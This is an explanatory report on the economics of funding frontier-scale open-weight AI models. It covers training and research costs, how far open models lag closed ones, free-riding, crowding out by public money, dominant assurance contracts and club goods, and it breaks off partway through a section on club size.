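# Whether pooled or public funding can sustain frontier-scale open AI models and their safety work

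## What open frontier models are, what they cost and who pays now

A large language model turns a request into text, code or other output using a long list of numbers called weights. A computer sets these numbers automatically during training, by repeatedly making predictions about huge amounts of data and correcting its errors. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI with GPT. Others let anyone download them. The strongest downloadable models of 2026 come mostly from Chinese companies, including Moonshot (the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek. Amazon joined these developers on 1 December 2026 with a model called Ergo.

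Software developers use these models heavily. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose, were downloadable, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight. That count covers only one service. Still, much of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing towards the training, and most of the strongest models were each trained at a single company's expense. Whether a consortium (several organisations that jointly pay for and govern one project), governments or donors could pay instead depends on the amount needed and on what kind of good the money buys.

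### Training, post-training and inference

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training process adjusts its weights slightly after each error. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the result in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a raw model whose quality shows in how well it compresses the information in text. The most expensive part of the second stage, post-training, is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces the behavior that scores well. Post-training teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant.

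Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer requests. The developer pays for training before anyone uses the model, while inference costs money with every request. If the model is downloadable, someone other than the developer can pay for inference.

### Open-weight and fully open

"Open" covers very different releases. An open-weight model has weights that people can download, regardless of the licence terms or what else the developer withholds. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and full training procedure. With the weights alone, a hospital can run the model on its own machines and adapt it to its records, but it cannot check what data the model was trained on. Nor could anyone outside the company rebuild the model if the company stopped supporting it.

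Nearly all prominent releases are of the first kind. Mozilla compared sixteen notable ones with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, the body that decides what counts as open-source software, and found that none supplied the information about training data that the definition requires. Some smaller models are fully open. For example, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

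### What kind of good a downloadable model is

A street lamp is a public good because one person's use of its light leaves no less for others, and nobody can stop a passer-by from using it. A members' swimming pool is a club good because members can share it with little loss to each other, while a locked gate keeps everyone else out. Free-riding means using a shared good while leaving others to pay for it, as when a household on a private road uses the lane its neighbours paid to have cleared of snow.

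The weights of a released model are close to a public good. Copying the file costs next to nothing and takes nothing away from anyone who already has it, and the developer can't recall it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited that permanence as a reason for caution about the strongest open models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Before release, the same file is a club good, since those who hold it can share it among themselves and exclude everyone else. Licences can restore some of that exclusion. Under a revenue-share licence, for instance, anyone can download the weights, but some commercial users must pay the developer. This restriction is contractual, and it works only where the developer can find the user and enforce the terms.

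Running the model is an ordinary private purchase, because somebody has to buy or rent the chips, and a chip that is busy with one customer's request cannot serve another's. Mozilla found that the best model a user could fit on one server scored ten points below the top of a widely used index of ability. The best that would fit on a single graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work) scored twenty-three points below. Of some 1,400 developers in Mozilla's survey, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a difficulty with open models, more than named any other difficulty. Users of a free model therefore get only the result of the training for free, and a sponsor has to find the money for that training in advance.

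### Where the money goes

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for less than half of what developers spend on research and development. They also pay for smaller trial runs, failed runs, tests of ideas they later abandon, computer-generated training data and models they never release.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) provides the best public evidence on how much of developers' research computing budgets goes to final training runs. It was published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations went into the models each company released, converted those into dollars, and divided by the disclosed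 spending. Final runs came to 12.3% of research computing at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, though MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model and falls to about 12% without it. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, but the finding that the final run is the smaller part of spending looks secure because it holds for companies of very different size in two countries.

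MiniMax and Z.ai spent far more on experiments than on final training runs, even though followers can read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and train on the output of their models. Training on another model's output, known as distillation, happens on a large scale. Anthropic, for example, has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Epoch AI concludes that copying has not been enough to remove the cost of experiments, so a consortium probably could not skip straight to the final run.

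Epoch AI compiled the following breakdown of operating expenses, which covers spending beyond research. The Anthropic column is the least certain because it rests on press reports of the company's own projections.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
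| Computing for serving | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, together with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |

Staff costs include pay in shares, which a public body or a charity could not offer. Money may also not be enough to build a leading open model. Dylan Patel, who heads the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, was asked why nobody had spent a few billion dollars on an American model better than Kimi or DeepSeek and given it away. He answered, "It's not money, it's talent", which Nathan Lambert (2026) quotes with approval in *Interconnects*. The most capable people mostly work at a handful of companies, and some firms that outspend the Chinese developers have fallen behind them. This is only an informed opinion, but a pool's budget would have to allow for it.

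The table has no separate lines for data or safety work. Computer-generated text falls under computing, while purchased material and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning fall under staff and other costs. The practice tasks are substantial, since Anthropic alone runs thousands of separate training environments. Safety work is equally hard to find in the accounts. It includes testing for dangerous abilities, building safeguards, and responding to faults and misuse after release, and some of it continues long after training ends.

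Serving, or running the model for users, is the cost that changes most when the weights are open. A closed developer pays for serving and earns its revenue from it. The developer of an open model can leave serving to users and hosting companies, so its sponsor avoids a large recurring cost but loses the income that would otherwise repay the training.

### The price of 10^26 operations

Engineers measure a training run in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A run of 10^26 (a one followed by twenty-six zeros) makes a useful example because laws in California and New York use that figure to mark out the frontier models on which they place safety duties. The formula that Denain and Wu use turns it into money:

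cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × rent per chip-hour

It needs three assumptions, all of which follow their figures from March 2026.

- **Chip speed:** 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the peak rate of Nvidia's H800 chip at the usual 16-bit precision.
- **Utilisation:** 25%. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Denain and Wu take 15% to 35% as the plausible range for pretraining.
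- **Rent:** $2.25 per chip-hour, the midpoint of a range from $1.50 to $3.00.

At a quarter of its peak speed, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 112 million chip-hours, or about 52,000 chips running continuously for three months. Renting them at $2.25 per chip-hour costs about $250 million. The total ranges from $120 million with the highest utilisation and lowest hourly rent to $560 million with the lowest utilisation and highest hourly rent.

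Training at 8-bit precision raises the chip's peak speed by about half, which would cut the middle figure to roughly $165 million if utilisation stayed the same. Reinforcement learning uses the chips less efficiently because the model spends most of that stage generating attempts. If a fifth of the operations went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the middle figure would rise to about $330 million.

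Developers normally keep secret how much computation they use to train frontier models, but on 4 December 2026 Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account of the disclosure, explains that better algorithms have lately improved the models' abilities more than larger runs have. The count includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. On the assumptions above, the final runs of many leading models probably cost less than $250 million each, which a mid-sized government or a few large firms could afford.

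Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that a claim about "most" models would still hold if Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, had used more compute. He guessed that the next generation might need about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. At the same prices, such a run would cost $3.8 billion, although newer chips should lower that. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, a newcomer without Anthropic's methods would need more operations to reach the same result.

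A programme costs billions mainly because of spending beyond the final training run. Suppose an organisation produces one model a year with a $250 million final run, and the run makes up between 9.6% and 22.6% of its research computing, as at the three companies above. Research computing then costs between $1.1 billion and $2.6 billion. At Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, research computing made up between half and three-fifths of all spending other than serving. Adding staff and other non-serving costs in the same proportion gives a total of roughly $2 billion to $5 billion a year. This is a rough extrapolation from a few companies, two of them well short of the frontier, and it could easily be off by a factor of two.

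The leading developers spend much more. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

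Much of that money pays for serving customers, a cost the sponsor of an open model could avoid. A fairer comparison is Anthropic's research and development budget, which R&D World puts at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, more than the big American drug companies spent. Despite the emphasis on algorithms, Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A few billion dollars a year might therefore buy a training run as large as those behind many of 2026's leading models, but not the research that keeps a developer in front. Anthropic's spending is also growing about fourfold a year, so a budget that a consortium negotiated one year would look small the next.

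### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models is usually measured by how many months earlier a closed model first reached the open model's score on a given test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) sets out this method and shows its main limitation, which is that a short lag can accompany a wide gap in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched the score of a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model at the time scored nine points higher on the same index.

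Several groups publish such figures, and they test different things. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and its *Open-weight models* collects separate measurements for particular skills. Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The independent tester Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, which yaroslavvb used. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported results on hacking ability from Britain's AI Security Institute. The newest estimates come from Lambert, who infers the lag from composite indices like the ECI.

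| Date | Test | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Composite index | Ergo six months; Chinese models four to six; earlier American models eight to nine | Lambert |
| 16 October 2026 | Epoch's index of cyber abilities | Six to seven months | Epoch AI |
| 23 September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About seven months | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | METR task length | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
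| 1 September 2026 | ECI | Five points | Mozilla |
| 9 August 2026 (date of report) | AI Security Institute's cyber analysis | Four to seven months | Semafor |
| 17 June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | 3.4 months, for GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb |
| 29 May 2026 | ECI, average since January | Four months, or eight points | Epoch AI |

A fair estimate is that open models trail closed ones by four to six months in general ability, and by somewhat more in the particular skills that Epoch AI has tested. The trend is less clear. Epoch's average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but the gap in points then narrowed over the summer. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 around professional work, coding, science and general knowledge, eight closed models scored higher than the best open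 one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Lambert thinks that the old version made open models look better than they were, and that the new one may give too little weight to the routine work they do well. In April, Lambert (2026) had already objected in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* to treating the gap as a single distance, because that hides which abilities open models have and which they lack.

These figures all compare publicly available models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's in-house version of the ECI, while Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, scored 179.4. Open models are therefore further behind the best existing models than the table suggests.

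Individual companies already give away models that are about half a year behind the frontier in ability. New funders would have to pay for something more, such as a smaller gap, fuller openness, better safety work, or a safeguard in case the current sponsors stop.

### Who pays now

Most of the money comes from single sponsors, each of which pays alone because its own gain covers the cost. A company's position on open models tends to depend on what it sells. Axios observes that makers of chips and other hardware profit from every additional model that people run, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue from models that only they can offer. Lambert adds that Nvidia also has a defensive motive, because if a few giant customers came to dominate AI, they could design their own chips and reduce Nvidia's profits. Amazon's chief executive says its customers want a good open model under their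 own control and worry about long-term dependence on China.

Corporate support of this kind lasts only as long as the business reasons for it, and sometimes ends when the person who championed it leaves. Lambert expects Nvidia to cut much of its support now that Jensen Huang has resigned as chief executive. Governments and donors have other purposes, and their projects have so far been smaller.

| Payer | Why it pays |
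|---|---|
| Chip and cloud sellers | Every good model that customers can run for themselves creates demand for the chips and data-centre time that these companies sell. |
| Model startups | Free weights bring users, reputation and recruits, which the company hopes to turn into paid hosting, custom work, licence fees or its next round of investment. |
| Governments | A public model gives a country's institutions and researchers something they can inspect and run without depending on a foreign supplier. |
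| Donors | Gifts can pay for research, and for languages and uses that have too few paying customers to interest a company. |

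## Whether rival firms would pay for a model anyone can download

In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (Interconnects, April 2026), Lambert argues that companies will eventually jointly fund a set of open models that whole industries use. Lambert considers this the only stable way to fund open models close to the frontier over the long run. The argument has four premises: training costs are rising, the companies that now fund open models alone will stop, other companies will want a secure supply of these models, and paying a small share of the cost is a bargain.

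### Lambert's four premises

The cost of building a competitive model is rising from millions of dollars to billions, and Lambert says this has already begun to push non-profits out of the largest projects. Rising costs strengthen the case for sharing because they make it harder for any company to pay alone. But they also mean that members must gain more in total for the shared model to be worth funding.

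Lambert expected sponsors to withdraw because the better a model is, the more a company can earn by selling access to it. Companies would keep releasing small models for customers to adapt, but fewer would give away their best. Meta had already shifted its focus from Llama, its family of open models, and Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai seemed to lack the money to keep up. Nvidia was best placed to continue, but Lambert saw three reasons it might stop. Its models could begin to compete with those of its largest customers, it could lose the chip profits that pay for them, or it could build a model so good that it would rather not release it.

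The record since April is mixed. In June, *Latest open artifacts (#22)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) described a growing number of organisations worldwide, many of them niche companies, releasing open models. Mozilla reported in September that a major American developer had returned to open weights. The number of open releases can grow without more of them being frontier-scale, so Lambert's prediction could still come true, though it had not by the autumn.

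The premise that companies want a secure supply is better supported. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that 32 technology companies and industry organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Dell, argued in a joint statement in July that open weights reduce the risk of depending on a single provider. But they were asking policymakers for support, and signing cost them nothing, so the statement is weak evidence that any of them would pay.

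Lambert thinks many companies would agree to pay a tenth of the cost of training a frontier model, or a fiftieth if the consortium grew large enough. Members might also get early access to the models and influence decisions such as their sizes. But a company that expects others to pay could spend even less by waiting and downloading the finished model.

Lambert's first instinct is that a consortium would fail, because training a model takes a focused team that builds for its own needs and doesn't try to serve everyone. But Lambert thinks the need for open models will eventually become strong enough to overcome this problem. Economists who study public goods have long doubted such reasoning, since a need that many companies share may not give any one of them a reason to pay.

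### When the joint benefit covers the cost

Suppose a programme to build open models costs $2 billion a year, and fifty firms would each gain $100 million a year from using the models. Together they gain $5 billion a year, so the programme is well worth its cost. For now, assume a firm gains the same amount whether or not its competitors have the models.

Paul Samuelson published the general rule for such cases in 1954. A buyer of an ordinary good, such as office laptops, goes on buying until one more is worth only its price. With a public good, everyone uses the same unit, so the right comparison is between the cost of one more unit and the benefits to all users added together:

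MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first user (what one more unit is worth to them), n is the number of users, and MC is the marginal cost of producing that unit. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, credits Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen with reaching the same condition earlier. Samuelson made clear that the right amount generally depends on how wealth is divided, because people's wealth affects how much they will give up for a public good. This matters less for firms, which can measure their benefits in dollars of profit and add them up.

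A firm deciding by itself counts only its own benefit. Suppose each firm's benefit grows with the square root of the budget and is $100 million at a budget of $2 billion. Samuelson's condition then gives a best budget of about $3.1 billion, where one more dollar is worth two cents to each firm and so one dollar to all fifty combined. But a firm acting alone stops paying once another dollar is worth less than a dollar to it, which here happens when the fifty firms' contributions total $1.25 million.

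An organiser also could not solve the problem by asking firms what the model is worth to them and charging them in proportion, because each firm would understate its interest to lower its bill. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) quotes Samuelson's observation that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Firms have an incentive to overstate their interest when the question is whether governments should support open models, as in the July statement.

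### Fifty firms and a provision threshold

In the square-root example, even a small budget buys something useful. But a frontier-scale programme may have a provision threshold, a sum below which contributions produce nothing usable. Suppose the threshold is the full $2 billion.

Without an agreement, a firm that pays $40 million on its own loses the money. Each firm therefore does best to pay nothing if it expects the others to pay nothing, and they can all remain stuck at paying nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, because no firm can do better by changing its decision alone. A threshold also creates better equilibria. If forty-nine firms have each paid $40 million, the last firm does better to pay than to let the programme collapse, because its $40 million secures it a benefit of $100 million.

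The outcome depends on how many firms share the bill.

| Firms that pay | Cost to each | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $40 million | $60 million | – |
| 25 | $80 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| 20 | $100 million | Zero | $100 million |
| 10 | $200 million | Loss of $100 million | $100 million |

Each of these firms would gain by paying a fiftieth of the cost but lose by paying a tenth. Any group of more than twenty would gain by splitting the whole cost equally, even if the other firms paid nothing. But such a group still has to form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that the smaller group faces its own collective action problem, and that its members may also resent those who don't pay.

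A firm can refuse to pay for an open model for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Alexander Tabarrok illustrates them in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998) with a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. Some people stay at home because they expect their neighbours to build the dike without them. Others are willing to help but stay at home because they expect too few neighbours to turn up, and a five-foot dike is useless. Even if everyone were willing to help, the town could still flood if people didn't know that about one another.

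The size of the group also matters. David Hume thought a thousand people could not agree on such a project because each "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense", a passage that Tabarrok (2017) quotes in *Making Markets Work Better* to dispute it. Mancur Olson (2008) explains in *collective action* that in a group of ten identical members, each receives a tenth of the benefit of whatever it does for the group, and in a group of a million, a millionth. Members of a small group can also see that their own decisions affect what the others do, which gives them a reason to bargain. Fifty firms are few enough to meet in one room, but each would receive only a fiftieth of the benefit it paid for. A smaller consortium would be easier to hold together, but its members would need to have more at stake. Five firms could cover the $2 billion only if the model were worth more than $400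 million a year to each of them on average.

### One firm that pays alone

Suppose that one of the fifty firms sells chips or cloud computing and values the model at $3 billion a year. It can pay the whole $2 billion without any agreement with the others and still gain $1 billion. The other forty-nine firms each get $100 million of benefit for free, or $4.9 billion in all. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small", and found it in military alliances, international organisations and cartels, where the largest members tend to bear more than their share of the burden. This pattern also matches how companies such as Nvidia support open models.

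A sponsor of this kind makes decisions for its own benefit. With the square-root benefits used earlier, the large firm would spend only about $1.1 billion, because the next dollar would earn it less than a dollar. The best budget for all fifty firms together would be $7.8 billion. The sponsor also decides how open the model should be. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models a developer that restricts access until the extra profit no longer makes up for the loss of future users, technical progress and reputation. The developer ends up more closed than would be best for society, since it ignores much of what outsiders gain from openness. The result concerns an idealised company, but it fits Lambert's expectation that firms will give away small models and keep their best ones closed.

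The arrangement is also fragile. If the sponsor's own gain fell from $3 billion to $1.9 billion, it would stop paying, even though the programme would still be worth $6.8 billion to the fifty firms together. The other firms could cover the missing $100 million for about $2 million each. A pool that tops up a willing sponsor therefore needs far less money than one that replaces it. But a sponsor who knows the others will make up a shortfall has reason to exaggerate it.

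### When public money replaces private money

Governments and donors could cover part of the cost, but private contributors may respond by giving less. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian identified the conditions under which this happens in 1986, extending an earlier result by Peter Warr. Suppose two donors give $60 million and $40 million to an open-model project, and the government then taxes them $30 million and $20 million and gives the money to the project. If each donor cuts its gift by the amount of its tax, the project still has $100 million and both donors have as much left to spend as before. Both were content with that outcome before the tax, so neither has a reason to give a different amount, and the public contribution adds nothing to the project's funding.

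Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the conditions for this result. The tax must fall on people who were already giving, and no one's tax can exceed their original gift. Donors must care only about the total and get no satisfaction from giving itself, and prices must stay the same. If the government taxes people who were giving nothing, they have no gift to cut, so the total normally rises.

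Public funding can replace more of a firm's spending than of an individual donor's. An individual cuts a gift partly because the tax has left less to spend, whereas a firm sponsors a model only as long as the next dollar returns at least a dollar. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* shows that when payoffs rise in proportion to money, as the firm's do, public spending replaces private spending in full, even if outsiders pay the tax. If the government put in $500 million, the sponsor that would spend $1.1 billion alone would cut its own spending to about $600 million, and the total would not rise until the government's contribution exceeded $1.1 billion. Fifty small firms with no agreement would spend almost nothing, so public funding would have little to replace. The risk of replacement is therefore greatest where a government funds the same kind of model that a company already gives away.

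Studies of charities have found that government grants replace anything from none to almost all of the same amount in private donations. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (James Andreoni, 2019) summarises the main ones. An early American study by Abigail Payne found that private gifts fell by about half the amount of the grant. Later work by Andreoni and Payne put the fall at about 75% of the grant across more than 8,000 American charities and close to 100% across more than 13,000 Canadian ones. Around two-thirds of the effect came from charities doing less fundraising once they had a grant. But grants from the British national lottery increased the recipients' total income, and small charities seemed to attract extra money from elsewhere. None of these studies concerned companies buying a technology they need, so the percentages are a poor guide to what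 a model's sponsors would do.

It also matters whether public money comes as a match or a fixed grant. *Do Government Subsidies Increase the Private Supply of Public Goods?* (Bergstrom and Andreoni, 1996) shows that subsidising each contribution raises the total under ordinary assumptions about what people want. In the sponsor example, a government that matched every dollar would lead the sponsor to spend $2.25 billion, for a total of $4.5 billion. If the government gave the same $2.25 billion as a fixed grant, the sponsor would spend nothing and the total would be $2.25 billion. The exact figures depend on the assumed square root, but a match works better because each dollar the sponsor spends adds two dollars to the total.

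When a project has a provision threshold, public money can attract private money. Andreoni notes that when no single donor can cover a project's fixed costs, there is always an equilibrium in which no one gives. Fundraisers try to avoid this by securing about 30% of the target from a few large donors before they announce the campaign, and a government grant can serve the same purpose. In the fifty-firm example, a grant rules out that equilibrium only if it exceeds $1.9 billion, because one firm would then pay the remainder alone. A smaller grant lowers each firm's share but leaves it dependent on the others. Current AI, a non-profit backed by France, Google's DeepMind and Salesforce, has commitments of $400 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*). If all of that went into the programme in a single year, the fifty firms would still have to contribute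 $32 million each.

### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

So far every dollar has counted equally, whoever paid it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many shared goods do not work this way. A flood bank is only as high as its lowest stretch, so the smallest effort sets the level of protection, which makes it a weakest-link good. When several laboratories look for a vaccine and everyone receives the best one, the largest single effort sets the level, which makes the vaccine a best-shot good. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free-riding to be least severe for weakest-link goods and most severe for best-shot goods, and their laboratory experiments supported this. A person who shirks on a weakest-link good also loses the benefit, while everyone can hope that someone else will make the effort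 a best-shot good needs.

The ability of open models is close to a best-shot good. A user who can download any of them will usually choose the best for the job, and fifty models that cost $40 million each are no substitute for one that cost $2 billion. The fit is imperfect because users need models of different sizes and developers learn from each other's releases. Contributions to a single project do add up once their total passes the threshold, so a consortium can combine many small sums into one large effort.

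Protection against misuse is more like the flood bank. Someone who wants help with an attack can pick whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so strong safeguards on one model do little good while an equally capable model is available without them. Hirshleifer's optimistic prediction about weakest-link goods may not apply here, because it depends on everyone responsible for a stretch of the bank also living behind it, whereas a developer may bear little of the harm its model causes.

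Because open models are best-shot goods, a consortium's model is worth only as much as it improves on the best free alternative. Open models already trail closed ones by only about four to six months. Suppose that existing free models give each of the fifty firms $80 million of the $100 million in benefits. The consortium's model would then add $20 million per firm, or $1 billion in total, which is too little to justify spending $2 billion. The case for a consortium becomes strong only if the sponsors of free models withdraw, as Lambert expects. A consortium formed then would have to assemble a team and get through its early failures while its members waited.

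### When competitors receive the same model

A model may be worth less to a firm when its competitors have it too, whereas a street lamp is just as useful to a household when its neighbours share it. Suppose that $30 million of each firm's $100 million gain comes from lower costs, which it would keep even if its competitors had the model, and $70 million comes from customers it would win from competitors without the model. Once all fifty firms have the model, no firm wins those customers, and the joint gain falls from $5 billion to $1.5 billion. The firms would then be right to refuse a $2 billion programme even if they could agree perfectly. For the programme to break even, each firm would have to keep at least $40 million of its gain when its competitors have the same model.

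The public might still want the programme to go ahead. If competition forced the firms to pass on their savings as lower prices, customers would get benefits that don't appear in any member's accounts. That would be a reason for public funding and would also explain why the firms didn't pay for the programme themselves.

Rivalry probably matters most for companies that sell models. In a comment on Lambert's essay, a reader of Interconnects compared a model consortium with the Linux Foundation, which supports the shared core of a widely used operating system. The reader argued that Linux companies compete through the products they build around that core, whereas AI developers compete through the model itself. Each member would therefore want the shared model to stay behind its own. The first signatures on the July statement are consistent with this. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft,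 Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all missing from the original list. OpenAI had signed by the time Xinhua covered the statement.

The objection is weaker for companies that only use models. A bank, a hospital group and a carmaker could share a model without competing with each other. A chip company may even gain when more firms run the model. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, which NVIDIA (2026) announced with eight outside members, is based on this interest, though Lambert regards it as one wealthy company's attempt to start a consortium. The most promising members of a real consortium would be hardware sellers and large users from different industries. They would still face the free-rider problem, and to train a frontier model, they would have to hire experts from the companies least likely to join.

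### Contracts that depend on everyone signing

An assurance contract addresses the fear of wasted money by binding each firm to pay only if enough others sign. Suppose the fifty firms each promise $40 million on condition that all fifty do so. A firm then can't lose money on a programme that too few others fund. It also can't free-ride, because a single refusal cancels the model for everyone, including the firm that refused.

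Everyone signing is now an equilibrium, but it is one of many. Tabarrok notes that such a game with twenty-five players has more than 33 million equilibria, and only one of them produces the good. Most exist because a firm that expects the contract to fail neither gains nor loses by signing. If signing takes even a little effort, such as a lawyer's time, the only remaining equilibria are that all firms sign or none do. Pessimism then becomes self-fulfilling, because a firm that expects another to refuse will not sign, and its refusal gives the others reason not to sign either.

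Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays the signers if the contract fails. The organiser sets three terms: the price S that each signer pays if the contract succeeds, the payment F that each signer receives if it fails, and the number K of signatures it needs to succeed. Suppose S is $40 million, F is $1 million and K is fifty. A firm's net gain is then as follows.

| What the other 49 firms do | Sign an ordinary assurance contract | Sign a dominant assurance contract | Refuse |
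|---|---|---|---|
| All sign | $60 million | $60 million | Zero |
| At least one refuses | Zero | $1 million | Zero |

Signing the dominant contract is better for each firm whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. Every firm therefore signs, the programme goes ahead, and the organiser never has to pay out. An organiser with no competitors could charge each firm almost its full $100 million and keep the difference, but competition between organisers should bring the price down towards $40 million. Tabarrok and two colleagues have since tested the idea successfully in laboratory experiments, according to Marginal Revolution.

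The organiser needs a backer who could cover up to $49 million in failure payments, a small sum beside $2 billion. Convincing the firms that one refusal will end the programme is harder. If forty-nine firms had signed, they could go ahead without the last one for about $41 million each, and it would be in their interest to do so. A firm that foresees this will try to be the one left out. The organiser could ask for only twenty-five signatures at $80 million each, but then half the firms would receive the model free, and every firm would prefer to be in that half.

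The most serious difficulty is that no organiser knows what the model is worth to each firm. If the contract needed every firm to sign, a single firm that valued the model at $30 million would cancel it by refusing to pay $40 million. Tabarrok also analyses the case in which each firm knows only its own value. When values are spread evenly from zero upwards and the group is large, the contract that earns the organiser the most succeeds only about half the time, even for a good that costs nothing to produce. For fifty firms with values spread evenly between zero and $200 million, which keeps the average at $100 million, Tabarrok's formula gives the organiser at most about $280 million on average after failure payments, a seventh of the programme's cost. The organiser can't charge more because each firm knows that its own signature will probably not decide the outcome.

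*scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection, that such contracts can raise little when it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. This suggests that the contracts would work best where such buyers are easy to identify, and large companies with known spending on AI are easier to assess than members of the public. An organiser who could find fifty firms that each clearly gained more than $40 million could use the simple version of the contract. If the organiser could also keep the model from firms that did not sign, signing would be a dominant strategy however many signatures the contract required.

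### What the theory leaves to be measured

The most important unknown is how much a firm would pay for a shared model that its competitors also had, beyond what it could already download free. In the example, the fifty firms' joint gain is $5 billion if they have no rivals and no free alternative, $1.5 billion with the rivalry described above, and $1 billion with a good free alternative. Only the $5 billion gain covers the cost. Surveys and open letters can't settle which case is most realistic, because firms have reasons to misstate their interest. Their current spending on closed models would help set an upper limit on what they would pay, and binding pledges would be better evidence.

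How the benefit is distributed among firms matters as much as the average benefit per firm. If a few firms account for most of it, one may pay for the model alone, or a small group may be able to agree to share the cost. If the benefit is spread thinly over thousands of firms, even a very valuable model could go unfunded. It is also uncertain how much partial funding would achieve, since a programme with a quarter of the budget might produce nothing useful or a good smaller model.

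All the examples treat funding as a single decision, but a consortium would have to raise money every year. This repetition lets members punish a firm that stops paying, by threatening to stop too, but it also gives each of them regular chances to leave. The calculations also assume that every firm pursues only its own profit and expects the others to do the same. Harrison and Hirshleifer note at the start of their paper that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. We would need evidence to know whether this also holds for companies contributing tens of millions of dollars.

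## What a consortium could reserve for its paying members

Each of the fifty firms in the earlier example could free-ride because it would receive the same model whether or not it paid its $40 million share. A consortium could reduce that temptation by reserving some benefits for its members. It would have to reserve enough to make membership worth the price while keeping the public release worth downloading.

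### How large a club should be

James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) uses a shared swimming pool as one of its examples. Each family that joins lowers the other families' shares of the bill but makes the pool more crowded. While the club is small, the saving outweighs the crowding. The club reaches its best size when the added crowding from one more family would offset the money it saved the existing members.

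Let C be the cost of the pool, n the number of members, and b(n) the value of membership to each of them when there are n. Each member's net gain is b(n) − C/n, which is highest when

−b′(n) = C/n²

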